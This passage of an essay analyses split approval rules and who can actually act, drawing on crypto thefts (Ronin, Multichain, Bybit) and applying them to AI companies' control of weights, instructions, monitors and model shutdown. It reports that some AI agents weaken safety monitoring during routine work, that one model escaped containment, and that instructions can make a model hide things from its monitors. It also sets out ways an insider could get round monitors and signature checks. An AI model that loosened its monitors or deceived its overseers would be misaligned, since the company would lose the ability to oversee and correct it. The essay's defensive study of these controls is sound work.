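Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing all five holders at once, for example by finding a flaw in the signing software they all use. In the other 99% of cases, the attacker still has to capture three holders separately. The total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, which is nearly ten times the original 0.116%. The shared failure accounts for about nine-tenths of that total.

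| Approval rule | Capture if the holders are independent | Capture with a 1% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 7 of 13 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

Adding holders can't bring the risk below 1%, and making each holder more careful hardly helps. If the five holders halved their individual risks to 2.5%, the total would fall only from 1.11% to 1.01%, but halving the chance of the shared event would cut it to 0.62%.

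The shared event only needs to reach three of the five holders, because any three are enough. It may not involve a mistake by anyone. If the holders' keys all rely on the same mathematics, somebody who broke it would compromise every key, which is the worry behind Chrome's plan to stop trusting P-256 keys. A common cause can also lock holders out, as when the pandemic kept ICANN's officers at home.

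The 1% figure is only an example, and nobody can work out the real one from a list of key holders. Past failures are a better guide to what key holders may have in common.

### Two certificate authorities with one owner

In 2016 browsers trusted both StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority (CA), and WoSign, a Chinese one. StartCom said it was independent of WoSign. That September, Markham (2016) described what Mozilla had learned about StartCom's ownership in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, a post to Mozilla's public forum. The SSL Store's *Root Programs Still Deciding the Fate of WoSign* quotes the conclusion that WoSign had taken full ownership on 1 November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla's policy required CAs to disclose a change of ownership, and according to The Register (2016), Mozilla believed WoSign had broken that policy.

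The two companies had the same owner, and Google (2016) reported that WoSign had also replaced StartCom's infrastructure, staff, policies and issuing systems with its own. Google also reported that managers at both companies had tried to mislead browser makers about this.

Either CA could already sign for any website under the web's any-one-of-n rule, so the merger didn't make forgery easier. It would have mattered a great deal under a design like ARPKI, where a bank chooses several CAs to check each other. If a bank had picked WoSign and StartCom, the same company would have controlled both.

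Hidden ownership also made it harder to discipline the CAs. Browser makers had banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated fingerprint function, from the start of 2016. According to The SSL Store, Mozilla found that WoSign may have issued up to 64 such certificates during 2016 and backdated them to 2015. The Register reports that Mozilla suspected StartCom of doing the same with a certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments processor. If a browser maker had punished only WoSign, the same people could have carried on as StartCom.

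A certificate doesn't show who owns the company that signed it. Mozilla found the connection between WoSign and StartCom by reading company registration documents and noticing changes in how StartCom issued certificates. The required audits hadn't revealed it, and Mozilla also criticised WoSign's auditors, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young.

### A threshold inside one cloud account

Multichain ran a "bridge" between blockchains, which locked a customer's cryptocurrency on one blockchain and issued a matching token on another. The customer could later exchange the token for the original cryptocurrency. Several servers, called nodes, controlled the locked funds through a form of threshold signing. The Singapore High Court's judgment in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) records a customer's claim that Multichain's terms described these nodes as "incapable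 of one-person control".

On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. The team then asked the node operators for help and learned that the operators' access no longer worked. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the company's explanation that the servers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account", which nobody else on the team could log in to. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* adds that the police had taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and the phrases that restore lost wallets.

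One arrest had therefore locked out every node operator. On 7 July, somebody moved more than US$127 million out of the bridge. Fantom, the customer that sued in Singapore, argued that this was possible only because the chief executive had ultimate control of the funds. Multichain didn't defend the case, so the court set out Fantom's account without testing it. The judgment doesn't establish who moved the money.

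By the smallest-group test, one person could control the bridge, and perhaps anyone holding that person's devices could too. Splitting the key among servers protects against an intruder who breaks into one of them, but it does little against the owner of the cloud account, who can usually copy or replace any server in it.

The court awarded Fantom about US$2.2 million, although Fantom said the theft had left Multichain without significant assets. The promise in the contract let Fantom sue, but it did not affect who could move the funds.

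### Four validators and a forgotten permission

Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, also had a bridge. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them, which is the most one company can run under a five-of-nine rule without being able to approve or block a withdrawal by itself.

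In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy demand and asked Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, to help it process free transactions. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, an attacker then deceived a Sky Mavis employee, used that person's access to reach the company's four validators, and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar-linked currency. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user couldn't make a withdrawal. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

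Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing any one operator. With nine separate operators, the chance of capturing the five needed is 0.003%. If one operator runs four validators and five others run one each, the chance is 1.1%, because the attacker needs only the main operator and any one of the others. If the main operator also has permission to sign for a fifth validator, the chance rises to 5%, the same as with no split at all.

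Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. That would help if enough separate organisations ran them, but not if Sky Mavis ran most of the new ones or collected permissions to sign for them. In the meantime, Ronin raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, which made theft much harder but lock-out more likely. If each validator has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that withdrawals stop rises from 0.09% to about 23%. Ronin had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

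### Three signers and one web page

In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, attackers got past a requirement for multiple signatures without stealing any signer's key. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the theft to about 21 February 2025. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from three authorised signers. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers got in by tricking one of Safe's developers.

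Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the signers probably saw. The attackers had changed Safe's page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. It showed Bybit's signers a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but what they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, which the attackers could then empty without further approval.

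Bybit controlled the keys, but Safe controlled the page that the key holders relied on when signing. The smallest group able to take the money was therefore whoever could change that page. Requiring ten signatures would have made an attack little harder if all ten signers relied on the same page. Bybit later said that outside investigators had found no sign of a breach in its own systems. That may well be correct, but the approval rule still depended on a system that Bybit didn't run.

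The signers could in principle have caught the substitution on their own devices, which display some transaction details before the user signs. Rivas and colleagues point out that the important details were in a form that is hard for people to read, and that a legitimate transaction the month before had looked much the same. They advise companies to assume that signers will sometimes approve transactions they can't read.

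They also suggest an independent service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. At an AI company, such a service could refuse any change that turns off a monitor, whatever the approval screen shows. It would need rules about specific actions, because looking for unusual patterns may not be enough. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes a security specialist who warns that transactions obtained by deception can look normal to AI models trained to find anomalies.

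### A method for finding the smallest group

In each of these cases, a list of key holders gave the wrong answer to the question of who could act. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a systematic way to get the right one. All three work for Havenlon, a Chinese security vendor, and they apply the method to their company's own product as well as to invented examples. In outline, it works as follows:

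1. Choose one specific action, such as releasing a particular payment.
2. Sort the people, machines and keys into trust domains. Anything that shares an administrator, an update system or a recovery process may have to count as one.
3. List every power that bears on the action, including the powers to update software, replace lost credentials, override a refusal or disable a check.
4. Write down each route to the action and everything it requires, including preparatory steps such as installing different software.
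5. For each route, list the domains that control those requirements, naming each domain only once.
6. Cross out any list that contains the whole of a shorter one.

The lists that remain are the smallest sufficient groups. In one example, a device signs documents. Signing normally requires two domains, one that sends the command and one that runs the device and can refuse. But a third domain, which handles maintenance, can install new software and use it to sign, even if the device domain would refuse. The remaining lists are therefore the command and device domains together, and the maintenance domain alone.

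In another example, any two of three approvers can approve a payment, but one identity service can replace all their credentials. Like the technician who could enrol new keys, that service can act alone, so an attacker needs to control only one domain. In the safer version, each approver has independent control of their credentials, which raises the number of domains an attacker needs from one to two. A separate domain must also release the payment, which raises the number to three.

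The analysis of Havenlon's product is more persuasive because its findings are unflattering to the company. Producing a signature normally takes five domains: a Linux computer, a user, an online service, a component called the Arbiter that checks requests, and a secure chip. Wu and colleagues found that the Linux computer can replace the certificates that the Arbiter uses to recognise the user and the online service, and then approve requests in both their names. This reduces the smallest group of domains known to be able to produce a signature from five to three, because the Linux computer still needs the Arbiter and the chip. Wu and colleagues leave open whether other routes exist, and they assume, but haven't established, that different parties control the Arbiter's and the chip's software.

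The method would have exposed the weakness at Multichain as soon as someone asked who paid for the servers. At Ronin, an analyst would also have had to know about the forgotten permission. The result is only as complete as the list of powers. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how long the analysis takes or whether different analysts reach the same answer.

The method also counts two domains with different owners as separate even if both run the same faulty program, since neither owner controls the other. Wu and colleagues say their results don't rule out failures caused by shared weaknesses like this. The 1% shared event therefore needs a separate estimate that includes the chance of several honest reviewers making the same mistake.

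### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Separate teams writing the same program can make the same mistakes, which a majority vote among the programs may then fail to correct. Engineers once hoped such a vote would correct nearly all errors because the teams would make different ones. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Capable programmers working alone had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

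Language models show a similar pattern, which matters because companies increasingly use them to review code and monitor other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Sharing a developer explains only part of this. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

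Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

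Letting the models read each other's answers could make this worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to adopt another model's error when that error resembles ones it already tends to make. A reviewer prone to the same errors as the model it checks would therefore be more likely to accept them.

These results give an AI company good reason not to multiply its AI monitors' error rates to estimate how often they will fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad changes, both will miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when the second always misses what the first misses, in which case the second adds nothing. The results come from legal questions and leaderboard tests rather than attacks, so they don't show how often two monitors would miss the same act of sabotage. To find that out, the company has to give both monitors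 the same difficult cases and count how many both miss.

### Reviewers who rely on each other

Adding reviewers can also make each reviewer less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave several reasons why adding guards may not always make a nuclear site safer. Any additional guard might be an insider who helps thieves, and guards who know others are on duty may pay less attention. Managers who feel well protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

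Adding reviewers can make each one less attentive, which can cancel the benefit of having more of them. Suppose one person who feels fully responsible misses 10% of harmful changes. If three people must all approve a change, and each misses 60% because they expect the others to look, all three will miss 0.6³, or about 22%, which is more than twice what the single reviewer missed.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar effect among AI agents. In one experiment, they asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on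 the same model, and usually repeated each set-up about 30 times.

The teams mostly let more sick patients go untreated than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models, and five points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice the harm, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, the gap was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers took those three behaviours into account.

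These agents were dividing up work rather than approving each other's decisions, so they weren't quite like key holders. But Srinivasan and colleagues also tried having separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager review every piece of work. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

Naming one of the eight programmers as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The appointment helped on most models, but unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

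The evidence is weaker on a second task, in which agents built a system for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points. The agents' failure to test and fix things consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study covered only Claude models.

The safety lead fits poorly with divided authority, because an agent that can change every file is an excellent target for capture. A company could keep most of the benefit by separating the duty to check changes from the power to approve them. It could assign each proposed change to one named key holder, who must test it and report to the others, and who can halt it. The change would still need three signatures, so an attacker who captured that person could try to mislead the other holders but couldn't act alone.

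### Does imperfect separation still help?

Under the numbers used here, partly separate key holders are still harder to capture than a single administrator. With a 1% chance of the shared event, the three-of-five rule carries a 1.1% risk of capture, compared with 5% for one administrator. The chance of the shared event would have to reach about 4.9% before the split stopped helping.

The Ronin case also supports the reply. Sky Mavis's four validators were poorly separated from each other, but controlling all four was not enough to steal the money, because the attacker still needed a fifth signature. If somebody had cancelled the old permission in December 2021, the attacker would have had to break into another organisation or give up.

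The reply is weaker where splitting control introduces a new shared weakness. Bybit used Safe's wallet because it wanted several signers, but this also made it rely on a supplier and a web page, and the wallet allowed control to be handed over in a single transaction. Rivas and colleagues think that a simpler wallet, built only for the transfers Bybit needed, might have prevented the theft. This doesn't prove that Bybit would have been safer without a threshold, since a single administrator using a simple tool could have lost the money in other ways. But a comparison of single and split control should include the shared risk of the system used to collect approvals.

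A higher cost also deters only attackers who have to pay it. Suppose gaining control of one key holder costs an attacker $1 million. A three-of-five rule appears to raise the cost of an attack from $1 million to $3 million, but if taking over the holders' shared approval page costs $1.2 million, the rule adds only $200,000. Even $3 million would hardly deter an attacker pursuing $1.5 billion or the weights of a leading AI model.

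People who believe the higher figure may also take more risks. Multichain's customers had reason to deposit more money with a bridge that supposedly no single person could control than they would have entrusted to its chief executive. Similarly, an AI company that believes its risk of capture is 0.12% might give up a slow outside review that it would have kept if it believed the risk was 1.1%. Splitting control, even imperfectly, is therefore usually worthwhile, provided that the company doesn't take more risks elsewhere because it overestimates the benefit.

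The amount of separation needed depends on the approval rule. If three of five holders must approve an action, no more than two should share an approval page, cloud account, recovery desk or employer. If three did, one failure could give someone control of approvals or lock the group out. The five holders therefore need at least three of each. Few organisations will pay for three of everything, and holders who all work for one company can't meet the employer requirement.

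## Splitting administrative power inside an AI company

Dividing administrative power among a company's employees can stop one careless or dishonest employee from acting alone, even though employees of the same company can't be fully separate key holders. xAI lacked that protection in 2025, when somebody changed Grok's standing instructions without approval twice in three months.

### Grok's instructions

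In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the edit broke its policies and circumvented its review process for such changes. xAI had a review process by then, but as in the earlier incident, one person could change the live instructions alone.

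xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It published the instructions within days. Outsiders can't inspect the extra checks, but there was soon some evidence about how well the promises worked. Late on 7 July, an update to other code that fed the bot added a set of outdated instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. By xAI's own account the update was active for 16 hours, a long time for a company that had promised constant monitoring.

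xAI called the July change unintended, so it wasn't a case of capture. But it shows that reviewing one file isn't enough if other code can add to what the model reads. A stronger check would sit on the server that loads the instructions. The server would assemble the complete fixed text, compute its fingerprint, and refuse to run unless two people had signed that fingerprint. This would catch a 3 a.m. edit and a faulty update alike, whatever route they took. It couldn't cover text that differs in every conversation, such as the post Grok is replying to, and whoever administers the server could still remove the check.

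### Anthropic's two-person rule for weights

Anthropic adopted a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It lists more than 100 security controls, including "two-party authorization" for access to model weights, so one person can't get access without another's approval. Other controls govern how staff change systems and limit which programs can run on staff computers.

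The two-person rule covers access to the weights. It doesn't stop one employee from editing Claude's standing instructions or adjusting a monitor, which need their own rules. The rule also protects less as more people are allowed to give the second approval. If five people can approve for each other and each has an independent 1% risk of capture, the chance that an attacker captures at least two is about 0.1%. With 50 people, it is 8.9%, far above the 1% risk from a single administrator.

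Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers, so the standard does not cover a foreign intelligence service that singles out the company. Anthropic's safety policy, as amended the same month, also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with lasting access to the systems that process weights, though Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against them. The exclusion accurately reflected what the company could achieve at the time, but these employees are the best placed to get around a two-person rule, because some of them maintain the machines that enforce it.

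Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so stealing such large files takes a long time. If a model's weights filled 2,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, the theft would take 200 days. The limit would still apply if two approvers colluded, unless one of them could change it. In 2025 Anthropic called this control preliminary.

Anthropic also reserved the right to change these measures, and to turn them off for a model that turned out not to need them. It can therefore reverse the two-person rule without asking the staff and customers who rely on it. Its description of the measures is now 18 months old, so the rule may have since become stricter, broader or narrower.

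### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that draws output from a model and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under study. If it finds something serious, it sends the job's identifying number to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the 35-second delay comes from a layer that temporarily stores earlier permissions, and that OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. Refusing the next request can't undo what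 an agent has already done, and an ordinary program the agent started may keep running.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is back. Crashing Control Room therefore wouldn't help an attacker keep a dangerous model running, but it would let a saboteur halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI is extending the fail-closed design to other research. Models that serve customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

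The order to stop can come from several places. The monitoring software can pause a job without human approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that also sends the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

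Senior managers also have a say over training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that research heads or vice-presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the safety argument, and that each of them can veto the run. Before that review, a colleague from outside the training effort looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

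An incident eight days earlier shows why the wording of such rules matters. On 20 September a monitor raised an alert about a research model within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A rule that pauses training when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped, because a person had acknowledged this one. The 30-minute rule, if it applied to this alert, should have ended the run about two hours sooner. Control Room might not have helped, because its 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job.

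### Loosening a monitor a little at a time

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents can weaken safety monitoring during routine work, so a rule requiring approval for changes to monitors has to apply to agents as well as people. An agent's credentials shouldn't count as one of the approvals.

People have reasons to loosen monitors too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, so someone under pressure to speed up research could free up computing power by monitoring less. False alarms are another reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent. The company deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often, while trying not to weaken it.

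Such adjustments are necessary, but each could loosen the monitor slightly, and after 20 harmless-looking changes it may miss what it once caught. To check for this, the company could keep a fixed set of recorded incidents, run every proposed version of the monitor on them, and treat a change as a loosening if the new version catches fewer. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed earlier tasks in which a model had misbehaved and checked how much its new safeguards caught. Whoever chooses the incidents has some control over the monitor, so the list needs protection too.

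### One person to stop, several to restart

These cases suggest an asymmetric approval rule. Any one key holder may stop a model or tighten its controls, but several must agree to restart it, loosen its controls or recover lost access. OpenAI's arrangements already partly follow this rule, since a monitor or a single senior reviewer can stop a run. They are looser for an individual agent's session. After a monitor pauses a session, the user who gave the agent its task can review what happened and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This leaves the decision to the person who knows the task best but also most wants it finished.

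The argument for letting one person stop a model is that danger signs are usually ambiguous. Suppose five key holders see the same worrying behaviour in a model that really is dangerous, and each independently has a 30% chance of being alarmed enough to act. The chance that they stop the model is 83% if any one of them can do it alone, but 16% if three must agree.

The drawback of the one-person rule is more false alarms. If each holder has a 2% chance of wanting to stop a harmless model, the one-person rule stops about 9.6% of harmless models, and the three-person rule stops almost none. Which rule is better depends on how often the danger is real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one worrying case in 100 is dangerous, the one-person rule is better as long as missing a dangerous model does more than about 14 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. Most companies would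 easily meet that condition, because losing an afternoon of computing does far less harm than having the company's weights stolen. The three-person rule could be better for a model that runs part of a power grid, because stopping it by mistake could do much more harm.

### Malicious stops

A disgruntled employee with a stop key can waste a great deal of money, but everyone will notice at once, the logs will show whose key it was, and three colleagues can undo the damage. Sabotage by stopping is therefore usually not worth the risk to the saboteur, except in three situations.

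A rule that lets any one holder stop a model may weaken oversight if it covers the model that monitors the others, because one person could then turn off the monitoring. Making the monitored models stop whenever their monitor stops (failing closed) solves this. The problem is harder to solve when AI also handles security. OpenAI expects models to soon carry out most of its security work, including defence against other models, so someone who could halt every model at once could remove most of the company's defences just before an attack.

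An attacker may also stop the system to exploit the recovery that follows. Restarts and account recoveries happen under time pressure, often through procedures that staff rarely use. Someone could prepare a false recovery request, then halt the system to have a reason to send it.

Tightening a control can do harm in the same way. If someone sets an alarm so sensitive that it goes off every few minutes, they haven't weakened any control on paper, but staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

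Limiting what one person can stop removes much of this danger. One person could halt any single job, but it would take two people to halt everything, or to halt anything on a short list of defensive systems. A company would have to agree on that list in advance and protect it the way it protects a monitor's settings.

### Emergencies and approval fatigue

A rule that three of five keyholders must approve a restart works well during office hours. At 3 a.m., each keyholder might have a 40% chance of being out of reach for the next hour, which leaves a 32% chance that fewer than three can respond. Giving keys to nine people and still requiring three approvals cuts this to 2.5%. But if each keyholder has a 5% risk of capture, adding the four people raises the chance that an attacker captures at least three keyholders from 0.12% to 0.84%.

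A company can avoid some of that trade-off by restarting in stages, as OpenAI did after its July 2026 shutdown. OpenAI considered each job separately before letting it resume, and a significant number were still paused in mid-August. Under an asymmetric rule, one or two people could bring back a restricted version, without tools or internet access, and the full group could decide about the rest in the morning. The group has to approve the restricted version beforehand so that the person on duty doesn't decide what counts as restricted.

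Frequent requests are a bigger threat to the rule than rare emergencies. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly pauses 0.5% of them. That means 50 restarts a day, or 150 approvals if each restart needs three people. If one pause in 1,000 is justified, a justified pause occurs about every 20 days, and an approver who agrees to every restart without reading the request will be right 99.9% of the time. Few people would stay attentive for long under those conditions. An AI reviewer could sort the requests first, though it may share the blind spots of the model it checks.

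It makes more sense to let the user alone resume a session after a routine alarm, as OpenAI does, and to reserve the three-person rule for alerts about serious breaches. The setting that separates routine alarms from serious ones then determines whether one person or three review a restart. Changing that setting loosens the control, so it should require three people too. The company can also measure its approvers' error rate by mixing invented dangerous requests with real ones and counting how many of the invented ones they refuse.

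### Approvers who answer to the same chief executive

Under an asymmetric rule, one employee with a stop key can halt a project that the chief executive wants. How much this limits the chief executive depends on whether the employee can stop the model again each time others restart it. If so, running the model in effect requires the consent of all five key holders, and one stubborn or bribed person can shut down the business. A company would be unlikely to accept that. It would add a rule letting three holders overrule the other two, and the chief executive would then need three compliant people to keep a dangerous model running.

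Three holders who would give in may not be hard to find, because one person sets all their salaries and could pressure them all at once. A 2% chance in a given year that the chief executive presses for a reckless restart and everyone gives in would be far larger than the 0.12% risk of an outsider capturing three holders. OpenAI's senior reviewers face the same difficulty, although the company says safety will count in the performance reviews of leaders responsible for training. That gives those leaders a personal reason to be careful, but their superiors would still judge whether they had been careful or merely obstructive.

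The stop key still has some value against a determined chief executive, who has to overrule a named colleague openly and get at least three people to put their names to the decision. Some will refuse, resign or tell others. This doesn't make an override impossible, but it is harder than secretly ordering one obedient administrator to act.

One reviewer at OpenAI is partly independent of the chief executive. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the company's safety and security committee, which can halt the release of a model. Fortune (2025) reported that under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Kolter would sit on the board of the non-profit that controls the company. He would not join the board of the business, but would have "full observation rights" at its meetings and access to the information it receives about AI safety decisions.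 The chief executive can't dismiss Kolter as he could an employee. But the committee depends on staff for information, and a board can't always use its formal power over the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

### Signed approval for a restart

If restarting a model requires several approvals, the company also needs a reliable record of who approved and what each approver was told. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes such a record for agents that have halted and can't safely restart themselves.

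The agent's software compares its behaviour with a fixed baseline and halts when the difference, or drift, grows too large. If the drift falls again within a set time, the software may resume without help. If it doesn't, a person has to decide, in four steps:

1. The software writes an evidence block containing the cause of the halt, the amount of drift, the time, a number unique to this event, and fingerprints of the baseline and of the agent's history.
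2. A registered person adds a decision block, which gives their name, their reasons, the scope of the decision, and whether they want to resume, refuse or change the baseline.
3. That person signs both blocks together with a private key.
4. The software checks the signature and the person's registration, and makes sure that nobody has used this approval before.

The software can't forge the person's signature, and the person can't alter the evidence afterwards without being detected. In the version with several approvers, each person signs the same two blocks, and the software counts each person once. The signatures stay separate, so an investigator can see who agreed. Adding or removing a registered person also requires a signed approval.

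Fernandez describes the scheme as an accountability mechanism and "not an access-control mechanism". A key holder can validly sign a malicious restart but can't deny it later. This modest description is fair for the basic version, which requires one signature. The version that requires several signatures also prevents one dishonest holder from restarting the agent alone. In Fernandez's tests, all 2,000 attempts to approve a restart with a single stolen key failed when the rule required two. The tests show that the program counts signatures correctly, but they don't measure how often two honest people would approve a restart they should have refused.

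One of the design's weaker points is that the halted system writes the evidence the approvers sign. If an intruder controls that system, the approvers may see a harmless explanation and give genuine signatures, much as Bybit's signers did. An independent monitor should therefore supply at least part of the evidence.

The other is the automatic restart. Whoever sets how much drift is acceptable, or how long the software waits before it calls for a person, can remove the signature requirement from halts that would otherwise have it. These settings have to be measured for each deployment, so somebody at each company will have the power to choose them. Fernandez tested six open models and found that the number of steps before a model drifted past the limit varied by a factor of 1.7 between models, while one didn't drift that far within 500 steps.

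*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a related record for work that passes through a chain of agents. A signed token states which person authorised the task and within what limits, and each agent adds a signed entry when it hands the work on. For joint authorisation, one person issues a token and a second person issues another that refers to it. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the chain without contacting a server. Dalugoda, too, says the protocol supplies the record and leaves enforcement to other software. In the first version, every signature in a chain uses the issuer's key. If one company service issued both people's tokens with one key, whoever controlled that service could produce both approvals alone, and the record would still show approval by two people.

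Records of this kind deter people who expect to be around when someone reads them. An employee with a career to protect will hesitate before signing a reckless restart. The records will not deter a spy who is about to leave the country or someone whose family an attacker has threatened.

### Five powers and one cloud administrator

We can test the whole arrangement on a hypothetical company with five key holders. It follows the asymmetric rule, except that two people are enough to change the standing instructions, because staff edit them often. Three holders can overrule a stop, and the person they overrule can't stop the same model again for a week.

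The company also employs a cloud administrator who isn't a key holder but can reset anyone's account, including the accounts key holders use to approve changes. The table gives the smallest group able to carry out each harmful act, first without such an administrator and then with one.

| Power | Approval rule | Harmful act | Without the administrator | With the administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
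| Copying the weights | 3 of 5 | Steal the model | 3 | 1 |
| Changing the instructions | 2 of 5 | Make the model deceive its overseers | 2 | 1 |
| Loosening the monitors | 3 of 5 | Silence an alarm | 3 | 1 |
| Stopping | Any 1 of 5 | Sabotage a useful model | 1 | 1 |
| Restarting | 3 of 5 | Bring back a dangerous model | 3 | 1 |

Two holders can't turn off a monitor, but even without the administrator they can instruct the model to hide things from it, which may work nearly as well. The company should either require three approvals to change the model's instructions too, or let two holders make only minor edits from a list that all five have agreed on.

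Like the technician who could enrol new keys, the administrator can approve anything by resetting three holders' accounts. If everyone has an independent 5% risk of capture, adding the administrator raises the chance that an attacker can silence the monitors from 0.12% to 5.1%. The stop row in the table doesn't change, but it doesn't show that the administrator can also reset all five accounts and lock every holder out, leaving nobody able to stop a dangerous model. Without the administrator, an attacker would need to control three holders to keep overruling the others.

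Resetting an account is a form of recovery, so under the asymmetric rule several people must agree to it. The company could give each holder a hardware device containing a private key and have its servers accept only signatures from those devices. The administrator could still restore someone's email after a forgotten password, but registering a new approval device would require the agreement of three existing holders and a day's notice to all five. An attacker who goes in through the accounts would then again need as many holders as the approval rule requires.

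An administrator who owns the cloud account can get around the signature requirement, as Multichain's customers learned. They could copy the disk that stores the weights, or replace the server that checks the signatures with one that doesn't. The company could require a second administrator to approve such changes. Two administrators would then be enough for copying, loosening and restarting, without three key holders, so the "three of five" on the company's chart would still overstate its security. To raise the minimum back to three people, the company could also require a key holder's signature, or encrypt the weights so that only a server whose chip attests that it is running the approved software can read them.

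Each repair makes it more likely that the company will be locked out. The company therefore needs a sealed set of spare devices, stored where the administrators can't reach it, in case three holders lose theirs in an office fire. If another employee keeps the spares, the chief executive can order that employee to unseal them.

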